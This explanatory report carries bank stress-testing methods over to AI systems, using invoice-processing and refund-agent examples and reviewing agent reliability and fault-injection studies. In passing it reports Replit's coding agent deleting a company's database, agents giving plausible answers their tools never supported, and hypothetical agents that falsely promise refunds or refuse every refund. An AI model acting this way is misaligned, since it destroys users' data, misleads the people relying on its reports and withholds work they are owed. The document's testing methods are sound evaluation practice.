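A bank learns more from a borrower-level test when the condition affects borrowers differently. The FDIC (2012), the agency that insures US bank deposits, suggests assuming that a key tenant leaves. If one tenant provides 60% of D's income, losing that tenant cuts D's coverage from 2.0 to 0.8. If no tenant provides more than a tenth of G's income, G's coverage stays at 1.35 or above. D then fails and G does not, even though D's ordinary ratio is higher.

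The number of borrowers who end up just above the line also matters. The FDIC gives an invented example of a bank whose commercial property loans add up to five times its capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses). Before stress, no loan has coverage of 1.0 or less. After stress, loans worth 50% of the bank's capital have coverage that low, and loans worth another 245% have coverage between 1.01 and 1.15, up from 30% before. A slightly harsher scenario could therefore have produced a much worse result. The FDIC mentions a uniform 20% cut in cash flow as a simple way to run such a test. That cut would have taken every loan that started at 1.25 or less, together worth 90% of capital, to 1.0 or below.

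### From single loans to the whole bank

A bank can stress test a loan portfolio bottom-up, by testing each borrower under the scenario and adding up the results. It can also work top-down, by grouping similar loans into pools and applying an estimated loss rate to each pool.

The OCC illustrates the top-down method with a hypothetical bank that has 600 units of loans in nine categories. The bank assigns each category a loss rate for a two-year downturn. Construction loans of 100 lose 20%, apartment-building loans of 75 lose 16%, and consumer loans of 50 lose 4%. Losses across all nine categories total 61.8. Construction makes up a sixth of the lending but about a third of the losses.

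Before loan losses and tax, the bank expects to earn 30 over the two years. It subtracts the 61.8 in losses and another 10 to build up reserves for later losses, then adds a tax benefit of 14.6, which leaves a net loss of 27.2. Capital falls from 88 to 60.8, and the ratio of capital to assets falls from 11% to 8.2%. The calculation fits on one spreadsheet, and the OCC considers this kind of analysis an acceptable starting point for most small banks.

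Top-down testing takes little work, but it doesn't identify which borrowers the bank should call. Its results also depend on the loss rates used, and the OCC warns that long periods of low losses can hide growing risk. Bottom-up testing identifies the weak borrowers so the bank can renegotiate with them, but it needs up-to-date figures for every loan it covers. The OCC doesn't require either method, but it suggests loan-by-loan analysis where that would help find particular problems.

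In an enterprise test, a bank must use the same scenario for all its separate calculations. If it assumes falling interest rates when it estimates loan losses but rising rates when it estimates funding costs, the combined result doesn't apply to either scenario.

The OCC illustrates the reverse test with an imagined bank that lends heavily to builders but spreads the loans over several regions. The bank assumes that its capital has fallen below the legal minimum and asks what could have caused losses in every region at once. Its managers can then judge how likely those conditions are and plan for them. The invoice company could likewise start from an unacceptable outcome, such as overpaying suppliers by $500,000 in one month without any clerk noticing. A clerk approves every payment above $10,000, so a loss that size would take at least 50 wrong payments. The company would therefore look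 for faults that repeat, such as a wrong exchange rate applied to a whole batch, rather than single misread invoices.

### Expected loss

A stress test estimates what happens if the scenario occurs. For its ordinary planning, a bank also wants to know what it should expect to lose in an average year. The Basel Committee (2005), in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*, breaks this down into three factors. (The committee is a group of national supervisors that writes international banking standards.)

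- Probability of default (PD) is the average share of similar borrowers who default within a year.
- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower is likely to owe at that point, including credit not yet drawn.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the percentage of that amount the bank fails to recover, for instance by selling the property.

Summed over all the loans i in a portfolio,

expected loss = Σ PDᵢ × LGDᵢ × EADᵢ

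A loan of $2 million with a 3% chance of default and a 40% loss given default has an expected loss of $24,000 a year. In a recession, the chance of default might rise to 12%, and the loss given default might rise to 55% because the building securing the loan would sell for less. The expected loss would then be $132,000, five and a half times as much, although the chance of default had only quadrupled.

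Because the factors get worse together, multiplying their averages understates the average loss. If one year in four is a recession, the loan's true average loss is $51,000 a year. Multiplying its average chance of default (5.25%) by its average loss given default (43.75%) and the amount owed gives only about $45,900. The Basel Committee therefore asks banks to use loss-given-default figures that reflect a downturn, where losses are worse in a downturn than on average.

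Banks treat expected losses as a cost of doing business and cover them through interest rates and reserves. They hold capital for years when losses are far above average. A portfolio's expected loss is the sum of the expected losses on its loans, but the chance of a very bad year also depends on how strongly borrowers' defaults are correlated.

### The 2009 test and its backstop

In early 2009, investors did not know which large US banks could survive the recession, and many assumed the worst. Regulators responded by simultaneously testing the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system.

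In his 2009 speech *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke described how regulators tested whole banks. The regulators set two scenarios for the next two years. One followed the consensus of economic forecasters, and the other assumed a deeper recession and a steeper fall in house prices. Each bank estimated its own losses and income under both. More than 150 examiners and analysts then spent ten weeks questioning the banks' assumptions, comparing similar loans across banks, correcting estimates that looked too optimistic, and running their own models on the banks' data. Finally, the regulators calculated how much more capital each bank would need to keep its capital above a set level at the end of 2010 if the worse scenario came true.

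The regulators named each bank when they published the results, which are normally confidential. The Federal Reserve (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, reported that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion under the worse scenario. Loan losses would reach 9.1% over two years, more than in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten banks were short of capital by a total of $185 billion. Asset sales, other transactions and better earnings than the scenario assumed had already covered about $110 billion, leaving $75 billion to raise.

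All 19 banks met the ordinary minimum capital standards at the end of 2008, many by a wide margin, but the test found that only nine had enough capital and ten did not. The test also used a stricter measure of capital. Nearly all of the shortfall was in common equity, the shareholders' money that takes losses first, rather than in total capital. Some of the split may therefore come from the stricter measure rather than from the stress itself.

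The test could have backfired, because publishing that a bank is weak can frighten off the investors and depositors it needs. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study of bank stress tests for people who evaluate AI, Judge explains that regulators could take this risk because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion. The Treasury could use it to recapitalise any bank that failed the test and could not raise the money elsewhere. According to Judge, regulators hesitate to run a public test that may reveal bad news unless they can contain the consequences. With the money in place, they could run a test that banks might fail, and investors had a reason to believe the result. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the test and the money as formally linked, because regulators set up the test under a Treasury programme that could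 supply the missing capital.

*Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) reports that nine of the ten banks found private money within the six months allowed and did not need the backstop. After the results came out, bank shares recovered and the price of insurance against the large banks' default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis. Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who was at the Treasury in 2009, also gives the backstop much of the credit.

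This account is plausible, but it comes from a single episode in which Barr and Bernanke both took part. The government was also guaranteeing bank debt at the time, and the Federal Reserve was supporting credit markets. We can't separate the effect of the test from the effect of the money, and if Judge is right, the test would probably have been milder without the money.

### Translating the method

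The table below carries the bank terms over to AI systems, with the invoice company as the example.

| In a bank | For AI | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | System | The invoice reader with its instructions, scanner, exchange-rate service and clerk |
| Default | Serious failure | Paying a wrong amount |
| Loss given default | Severity | The share of the invoice that the company never recovers |
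| Loan size | Exposure | The number and value of the invoices it handles |
| Recession | Adverse condition | The exchange-rate service stops responding |
| Capital | Safeguards and tolerance | The clerk's approval, and the loss the company is willing to bear |

Exposure is how much depends on a loan or a system, and severity is how much harm a failure does. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) similarly adapt these measures to AI agents, which take actions as well as give answers. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by a "blast radius", which replaces exposure. Both are economists in the Federal Reserve System, writing in their own names.

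The formula can change which failures look important. The invoice reader gets 0.5% of printed invoices wrong and 40.5% of handwritten ones. Suppose that in a month it handles 950 printed invoices averaging $2,000 and 50 handwritten ones averaging $400, and that the company never recovers 5% of the value of a wrongly entered invoice. Then

printed: 950 × 0.5% × 5% × $2,000 = $475

handwritten: 50 × 40.5% × 5% × $400 = $405

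Handwritten invoices cause 81% of the errors but only 46% of the expected loss. A company that wants to reduce its losses rather than its number of errors might therefore start with the printed invoices, or with whichever problem is cheaper to fix.

The coverage ratio is harder to apply to an AI system. It measures how far a borrower is from failing, whereas a right or wrong answer shows only whether the system failed. But a tester can measure the margin in some parts of a system. If the clerk has time to check 60 payments a day and the rules send 40, coverage is 1.5. If a colleague's absence then cuts the clerk's time by 25%, to 45 payments a day, while a batch of unusual invoices raises the number of checks to 48, coverage falls to 45 / 48, or 0.94, as for the owner of the office building. The clerk must then fall behind or check less carefully, even though the model is no less accurate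 than before.

The four kinds of test are easier to apply to AI systems. Testing the invoice reader alone corresponds to a borrower-level test, and testing all the company's AI systems under one scenario, such as an outage at their shared supplier, corresponds to a portfolio-level test. An enterprise-level test would add other failures during the outage, such as a telephone system that stops working. Most published benchmarks score each model by itself, so they have no counterpart to the portfolio-level and enterprise-level tests.

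In a typical bank stress test, according to Judge, the regulator writes the scenario, the bank supplies the data, and the regulator's model calculates the losses. An AI vendor that chooses the conditions, runs the test and reports the score does all three jobs itself. A buyer can at least write its own scenario.

### Where the translation fails

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which introduces Judge's study and seven others, says that no analogy fits AI perfectly. US bank supervisors have also been cautious. *R-BED* (2026) notes that their guidance on managing model risk, revised in April 2026, does not cover generative or agentic AI.

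The most immediate obstacle is that AI has little loss history. In 2009, regulators could compare their estimates with bank loan losses going back to 1920. Nobody has a comparable record for language models that process invoices, and a record from models of two years ago would be of little use for predicting losses from today's. Nagaraj and Lee call all their numbers illustrative and say that calibrating them against real data is the central problem they leave open. A company can usually work out its exposure and make a fair guess at severity, but its estimate of the probability in the formula may be wrong by a factor of ten.

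This mainly affects expected loss, which needs a probability for every condition, and top-down testing, which needs loss rates from earlier downturns. A borrower-level test needs neither, because it only shows what happens if the condition occurs. The company can disconnect the exchange-rate service and see the result without knowing how often the service will fail. Banks can also lack relevant history. In 2009, the mortgage loss rates in the worse scenario were far outside what commercial banks had experienced.

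Unlike recessions, attackers also choose their targets, so the probability of failure depends on what the attacker stands to gain as well as on the system. Nagaraj and Lee treat an accident, such as a faulty update that reaches many systems, the same way as an economic shock. In their model of a deliberate attack, however, the attacker chooses the quantities that nature would otherwise determine. Banks face fraud too, but Bernanke said that the 2009 test left out operational risk, which includes fraud.

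An AI system can also change faster than the property behind a loan. An office building and its leases change slowly, and the OCC considers it sound practice for a small bank to test its loans at least once a year. A vendor can replace the model inside the invoice reader overnight, so last month's stress test may not apply to the current system.

Banks can add up their losses because they measure them in a common unit, money. The invoice company's losses are also mostly in dollars. But a hospital that uses AI to sort patients may have to weigh a missed heart attack against a leaked medical record and an hour of a nurse's time. It could put a price on each, but the total would then depend mostly on the prices it chose. Nagaraj and Lee keep different kinds of harm separate, and their measure of risk gives a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards rather than a single number. This avoids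 arbitrary prices, but the hospital may not be able to tell which of two systems is riskier.

The last row of the table is the weakest because capital absorbs a loss after it has happened, whatever the cause, while a safeguard works only against particular failures. The clerk's approval can stop one payment of $200,000 but not a hundred wrong payments of $2,000. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no analogue of capital, and replace that step with deciding how tightly to contain the agent. They also prove that when harm is irreversible, no amount of detecting or undoing can substitute for prevention. This result is less sweeping than it sounds, because the proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. When a clerk approves a payment before the money leaves, review either can intercept it or counts as prevention.

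The company has something like the 2009 backstop if it still has staff who can pay its invoices by hand. It can then give the system a hard test and switch it off if it fails. If the company has let those staff go, it can't easily act on a bad result, and its managers, like a regulator without funds, have a motive to choose a test that the system will pass.

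## Choosing adverse conditions and building them

A company that wants its system to pass a stress test can usually find conditions the system will survive. This is harder if the company works out the conditions from the outcomes it can't accept and writes those conditions down before the first run.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds, where a mistake can immediately lose the shop money. The agent consists of a language model, written instructions and three tools: one looks up orders, one looks up past payments, and one issues refunds of up to $200. Staff handle larger refunds.

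### Fixing the system

The shop first records the model and its version, the instructions, the tools and their permissions, the refund limit, and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. If any of these changes, the test result may no longer apply.

The model's version is hard to verify when a vendor hosts it. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, points out that the model names in the study's logs are labels supplied by the service and don't prove which revision answered. The shop should therefore also record the test dates and repeat some ordinary tasks at the end of the test to check whether the model's behavior has changed.

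The settings also have to stay the same in ordinary and stressed runs. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested methods that steer a model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity. They chose each method's strength once, on held-out data, and kept it for every later test. One method raised a small Llama model's score on a hallucination task from 0.59 to 0.78, but the score fell to 0.67 when the researchers put a different role description before the question. Retuning the strength might have recovered some of the loss, but operators don't usually retune a system for each customer.

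### Working back from unacceptable outcomes

Next, the shop starts a reverse stress test by listing the outcomes it can't accept. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this kind of test suits AI agents particularly well, because it helps most when the tester can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance. Customers can write anything to the shop's agent, but only a few of the things it could do with a refund would be serious.

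Existing rule sets can supply a first draft of the list. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked an airline's customer-service agent for refunds larger than what the customer had paid, changes the customer had not asked for, skipped identity checks, and exceptions granted to people who pleaded or threatened.

*STPA*, a method from safety engineering, offers a template for working back from a loss to its causes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to AI in a table that goes from a loss to a hazard, then to a type of scenario, then to a causal factor. If the loss is a refund paid twice, the hazard is that the agent can send a second refund before it knows what happened to the first. In the scenario, the first refund goes through but its confirmation gets lost. The causal factor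 is that the agent treats a missing reply as a failure and tries again. The shop can then build a test that reproduces the lost confirmation.

| Unacceptable outcome | Possible cause | Condition to build |
|---|---|---|
| The shop pays a refund twice | The confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again | The refund tool pays, then reports a timeout |
| The shop refunds more than the customer paid | The order tool changes its format and the agent misreads the price | The tool gives prices in cents instead of dollars, and labels them as cents |
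| A stranger gets the refund | The agent takes an order number as proof of identity | The caller knows the order number but not the account's email address |
| The agent promises a refund that never arrives | The agent treats a failed request as done | The refund tool returns an error and pays nothing |
| The agent refuses a refund that is due | The agent misunderstands an unusual request | The customer writes in fragments, with typing errors |

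Xu built a system that carries out an agent's actions on alerts, support tickets and case records, then broke it on purpose. When an action succeeded but the reply got lost or came late, a simple version of the system repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. When the system crashed and received the same request again, each of three simpler versions repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials. The version with full safeguards gave each action a permanent identity so the receiving system could ignore repeats, and it produced no duplicates in either test.

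Xu also removed the step in which the system checks, after a crash, whether the action took place. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 of the relevant trials the system couldn't determine whether it had acted. A shop with this weakness wouldn't issue a refund twice, but it might leave a customer waiting for one that was never sent.

Xu scored these trials using a record kept by the receiving system, separate from the log of the system under test. The shop should likewise count refunds in its payment provider's records instead of relying on the agent's closing message. It also needs to read the whole conversation. Rabanser and colleagues note that if an agent skips the identity check and the caller happens to be the account holder, the outcome is correct, but the next caller could exploit the same shortcut.

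Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses in every version of the system, so the model's randomness could not cause differences between versions. But a replay can't show whether a live model would decide to send the refund again, so the shop has to run its agent live. Working back also finds only the causes that somebody thinks of, which is a reason to add a search that the tester adapts after each result.

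### Severe but plausible

A test condition needs to be hard enough to reveal a weakness and likely enough that somebody will act on the result. The shop's logs are the best place to start, since they record how long the payment service has been down and how customers write. But conditions can be worse than any on record, as the mortgage losses in the 2009 bank scenario showed.

A new system has no logs, but reports from similar systems can partly make up for this. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public projects that supply tools to AI agents. A language model sorted the threads by type of failure, and two researchers checked a sample. Of the 13,824 failures that the team could use, 71% were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed results with no error message, and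 10% were delays or missing replies. A tester who only simulates timeouts would therefore miss most of what people report. These percentages don't show how often a tool fails, since they are shares of reports, and people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that goes away.

The shop should set several levels for each condition. For the lost confirmation, a mild level might delay the reply by ten seconds, a moderate one lose the first reply of the conversation, and a severe one lose them all. For the customer's wording, the mild level might use synonyms, the moderate one typing errors and fragments, and the severe one a request spread over several messages with a correction halfway through. If the agent handles the moderate level but not the severe one, the shop learns roughly how severe the condition must be before the agent fails.

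### Controls and combinations

The agent will fail some tasks even without stress, so the shop needs a control run of the same tasks on the same system with nothing broken. Iannillo and colleagues ran two controls, one without the fault-injection software and one with it attached but passing everything through unchanged. The second would show any harm done by the software itself.

Both the control and the stressed runs need repeats, to separate the effect of the stress from chance. *ReJump* (2025) checks the effect of rewording by dividing the spread of results across wordings by the spread across repeated runs of one wording. A ratio near 1 means that rewording makes no more difference than chance. Tests also need more than one wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked 20 genes from a fixed table and gave very stable answers to each prompt, but for some models two nearly identical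 prompts produced lists with little overlap. Those prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference may have been justified.

The shop should begin by changing one thing at a time, so that it can tell which change caused a failure. Banks call this sensitivity analysis. It takes some care, because one change can introduce another. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded multiple-choice questions but kept the answer options in their original order, since reordering them can also affect accuracy.

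The next step is to combine conditions. A customer who sends several short messages causes no trouble while confirmations arrive, because the agent can see that it has already paid the refund. If the confirmation is also lost, the agent may treat the next "refund pls?" as a new request. A quick calculation helps to spot such cases. If the agent keeps 95% of its ordinary success rate under one condition and 90% under another, and the two effects are independent, it should keep about 85% under both (0.95 × 0.90). A result of 60% would mean that the conditions make each other worse.

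Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. With five conditions, each either absent or at one of three levels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 set-ups, and running 40 tasks five times in each takes 204,800 conversations. Testing the conditions one at a time takes 16 set-ups, including the control, or 3,200 conversations. Testing all ten pairs at the moderate level adds another 2,000. Doing both seems a reasonable compromise for a team that can run the conversations automatically.

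Before starting, the shop should write down what it will report. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) is about people who use AI, but its list also works for a system: the function to protect, the baseline, the exact challenge, the observation period, and the measurements that help explain the result. Its framework also reports performance under normal conditions next to performance under stress. Reporting both would expose an agent that never makes a wrong refund because it sends every customer to staff.

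### The Princeton protocol

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton applied most of these steps to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and can change bookings and issue refunds. The agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

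The protocol has four main parts.

- The agent attempts each task five times under ordinary conditions. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in word choice for the models that allow it.
- GPT-4o writes five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typing errors and fragments.
- Each tool call has a 0.2 probability of triggering a fault. Timeouts make up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, refusals because of too many requests 20% and network failures 15%. The rest are incomplete, malformed or empty replies.
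- The tools change their format but not their content. For example, a field named "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM.

From the repeated runs, the researchers calculate outcome consistency. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's consistency is the average over all T tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

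The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². An agent that approves the same refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04 on that task. It scores 0.36 if it approves the refund in four runs, and 1 if it approves it in all five.

An agent that succeeds in zero out of five runs also scores 1, because the measure is designed not to reflect how good the agent is. The related measure pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed, does reflect this. With only five runs, the score also overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and lopsided results are common.

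For each kind of stress, the researchers calculate a robustness ratio:

robustness = min(accuracy under stress / ordinary accuracy, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. One that improves under stress scores 1, so the ratio can't show gains.

The ratio can mislead readers who don't also see the accuracy. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* results page reports a robustness score of 0.98 on the airline tasks, averaged over the three kinds of stress, but the model completes only 20.5% of the tasks. Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page reports 42.3% accuracy, a fault ratio of 0.81 and a rewording ratio of 0.74, which works out to about 34% accuracy with faults and 31% with rewording. Although Claude 3.5 Haiku is less robust, it is still more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku in every condition.

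### Faults tolerated, rewording not

Most of the 15 models coped well with faults and altered formats, with ratios close to 1 on the airline tasks and high on GAIA. Rewording caused more trouble. The most advanced models lost little on the airline tasks, but several models dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a broken tool might be expected to do more harm than a casually worded question. They suggest that the airline's tools leave only a few valid courses of action, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start a completely different web search.

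Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* page has figures for 12 agents. They kept 77% to 100% of their accuracy when faults occurred, with a median of about 97%, and 60% to 94% when tasks were reworded, with a median of about 86%. Eleven of the 12 lost more accuracy to rewording than to faults. Rewording hurt the less accurate agents more. The six most accurate agents all kept at least 87% of their accuracy, while the other six kept 60% to 84%.

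*NeMo Data Designer* (2026) reports that the scores of early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models varied by as much as 15 percentage points across phrasings of the same questions, and that training on varied prompts roughly halved the variation. Testers should write new paraphrases, because a model may have trained on the old ones.

The other results from the Princeton study were mixed. Outcome consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke fewer of the airline's rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and how well agents judge their own chances of success, improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose steadily.

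The faults were mild, which makes the contrast between faults and rewording less surprising. In the published pseudocode, the software that triggers a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so the agent sees a fault on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 10.5%). An agent that makes ten calls per task would see no faults in about four tasks out of five. The paraphrases came from the most lifelike of four settings and were full of slips and shorthand. Because the study compares weak faults with fairly strong rewording, it doesn't establish that agents handle faults better than rewording in general.

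Harsher faults give a very different result. Iannillo and colleagues tested two open models from OpenAI on 25 tasks in three software frameworks. They used faults in the proportions they had found in public reports. About 91% of the faults in that mix are permanent, meaning they recur on every matching call, so retrying doesn't help. The average task-completion score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 on a ten-point scale. The larger model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the smaller one did.

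The models and scoring differ from Princeton's, so the severity of the faults may not explain the whole gap. Some tasks may also have been impossible once a tool had failed for good, and the best an agent could do then was say so. Both kinds of fault matter for the shop, because a brief timeout tests whether the agent retries safely, and a refund service that is down all day tests whether it tells customers the truth.

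Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold could produce different results. Iannillo and colleagues found tentative signs of such a difference. LangChain, one of their three frameworks, lost less performance under faults than the other two, though it also received fewer faults than one of them.

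### Whether an artificial stress predicts a real one

An injected timeout is useful only if the agent reacts to it much as it would to a real outage. Medical imaging is a good field for studying whether artificial conditions affect a system much as real ones do, because researchers can compare an artificial change of scanner with a real one.

Hospitals often test image classifiers by making ordinary pictures brighter, blurrier or higher in contrast. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a more realistic change. They trained a generative model on chest X-rays labelled with scanner type and the patient's recorded sex. To make a test image, the model converts a real X-ray into numbers that describe that image, then switches the scanner label and rebuilds the image from the same numbers. The result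 should look like the same patient's chest X-rayed on a different machine.

The researchers trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on images from one type of scanner, then measured how their performance changed on the artificial images, real images from the other scanner, and ordinary images altered by older methods. The patients in the real images had the same mix of ages and pneumonia cases as the original group, so that differences between patients would not be mistaken for differences between scanners. The researchers repeated the test for a change in recorded sex, and for a change in both scanner and sex. They also tested changes of mammography scanner, using classifiers that grade breast density.

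| Real change | Correlation with counterfactual test | Correlation with best older test |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| Both together | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | lower |

Performance dropped when classifiers moved to Philips X-ray scanners. The older tests consistently underestimated the drop, with an average error of at least 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.017 for the counterfactual test. Performance rose on scanners from the other manufacturer, IDC, and only the counterfactual test showed a rise. The counterfactual test had the smallest average error in nine of the 11 changes that Stammel and colleagues examined. However, it underestimated the drop on one mammography scanner by about 0.03, barely better than the older tests.

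For a hospital choosing between classifiers, the correlation of 0.93 is less useful than it looks, because it pools nine classifiers that moved to IDC scanners with nine that moved to Philips ones. A test that gets those two directions right will have a high correlation even if it can't rank the classifiers within each group. The researchers also report a Kendall's τ of 0.49, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

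Eighteen classifiers form 153 pairs, so a τ of 0.49 means that the rankings agreed on 114 pairs and disagreed on 39. If every classifier did better on IDC and worse on Philips, the rankings agreed on all 81 pairs that span the two groups but on only 33 of the 72 pairs within a group, slightly fewer than the 36 expected by chance. A hospital could use the test to learn which change of scanner to worry about, but apparently not which classifier would handle it best. The test did better on recorded sex, where τ was 0.70 and the rankings must have agreed on at least 49 of the 72 pairs within groups.

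The method also needs images from the new scanner to train the generative model, so it can't simulate a machine that nobody has yet used. It doesn't need diagnoses for those images. No radiologists assessed whether the generated images were realistic. The researchers ran each older test at only one strength, so those tests might have done better at others.

Simple alterations work better in some other settings. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues studied models that label every part of a street scene. Average performance on artificially damaged photographs correlated strongly with performance on real photographs taken in bad weather or poor light. Individual alterations were less dependable. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), performance under artificial snow correlated strongly with performance on the real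 photographs, but performance under artificial fog or altered brightness correlated only weakly.

There is less evidence for agents. Princeton's *Key Findings* page describes models as tolerating real infrastructure faults, but the study simulated those faults. The researchers also argue that their measures could have given warning of three public failures, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database. But they matched the measures to the failures after the fact and did not test the systems involved. Once the shop's agent is in use, the shop can run a better check by comparing the simulated outages with conversations from days when the payment service really was down.

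### Common design errors

**The change alters the right answer.** A paraphrase test assumes that the correct response stays the same. Romanou and colleagues define a valid change this way, and warn that even typing errors and split words can alter the correct response. In *perturber* (2026), an AI judge rated all formatting changes as preserving a question's meaning, but only 74% of changes to individual words. The rate also varies with the model that writes the paraphrases. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), researchers read 50 paraphrases from each of three models and judged 96% equivalent to the original for one model, 78% for another and 62% for the third. Nearly all were fluent, so a quick read for style would not have caught the changes in meaning.

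Paraphrases that change a question's meaning can make a sound system look fragile. Suppose an agent gets 90% of questions right regardless of wording, but only 62% of the paraphrases still ask the same question. If the agent gets no credit on the rest, its accuracy on the paraphrased set falls to 56% and its robustness ratio is 0.62, close to the worst on Princeton's GAIA list.

The Princeton paper's own examples show how easily a paraphrase can change the task. In one, a customer's "3 checked bags" become "a few bags with me", three in total, which could mean hand luggage. The main results did not use the setting that example comes from, but they did use the setting of a second example. There, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the paraphrase asks directly about Paris, which is easier because the agent no longer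 has to work out the city.

Testers can catch most such errors by checking a sample. For agents with tools, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) uses a five-point scale on which low scores mean that the correct tool call may no longer be clear. AI judges can check first, but *SPARTA* (2025) reports that they often accept paraphrases that read like riddles, so people should check some of the results too. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), annotators confirmed 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs that had passed automatic checks.

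The shop should also test changes that ought to alter the answer. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests AI graders this way, using both rewordings that should not change the verdict and reversals that should. For the refund agent, the tester could move the purchase date outside the return period. An agent that refuses every refund would pass every paraphrase test, but it would wrongly give the same answer for both dates.

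**The severity is unrealistic.** Stammel and colleagues note that a weak change may have no measurable effect, while a strong one may produce images that no scanner would. The right strength also varies between models and datasets, so a single arbitrary level can make nearly any system look robust or fragile. Testers should also check how much stress the system actually received. No fault occurred in 12% of the stressed runs by Iannillo and colleagues, often because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs raised the average drop from 60% to 67%.

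**A stress test needs a control run.** Iannillo and colleagues found 27 stressed runs out of 450 in which the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no support from its tools. In one, it worked out a set of unit conversions from memory. Agents also gave unsupported answers in 21 of the 450 runs in which the fault software passed everything through, and in 16 of the 450 without the software. Most of the guessing therefore had nothing to do with the faults, but without these control runs it could have been attributed to broken tools.

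## Searching for failures with a tester that adapts

The shop's test conditions so far are a fixed list written before the first run. A fixed list makes results comparable, but it understates how badly the refund agent would do against someone seeking money they aren't owed. Suppose the list has ten kinds of misleading request and the agent handles nine correctly, for a score of 90%. A fraudster who tries all ten will find the one that works, get paid, and use only that one from then on.

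Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that image classifiers' accuracy averaged over several kinds of attack was 23.5 points higher than their accuracy under the worst kind. The figure comes from a single independent researcher, but it fits a well-known pattern in which many safeguards that held up in their developers' own tests have failed stronger or better-aimed ones.

A published list of failures also loses value because developers can train on it. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models on failures that its own search had found. Scores on error-prone questions rose, with most of the gain from the first 150 to 200 examples, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same. A vendor could do this with any public stress test and leave the unlisted failures in place. Lists can also become outdated as models improve. *Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and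 colleagues, 2025) reports that fixed distracting passages have little effect on current models, so it searches for new ones based on how the model responds.

### How adaptive stress testing works

The best-documented search method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The tester is a program that controls whatever is uncertain in a simulation, such as how the pilots fly before they receive an instruction. At each step, it picks a disturbance and the simulation moves forward, until a failure occurs or time runs out.

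A tester with complete freedom can nearly always cause a failure. An oncoming car can swerve into any other car at the last moment, for example, and the crash says little about the car it hits. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the likeliest path to failure. If p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of disturbance x in situation s at step t, the tester maximises

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

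over all runs that end in failure. It learns to do so from three rewards:

- at every step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is a bigger penalty the less probable the disturbance is
- at the end of a run that fails, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run that doesn't fail, a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as how far apart the aircraft were at their closest

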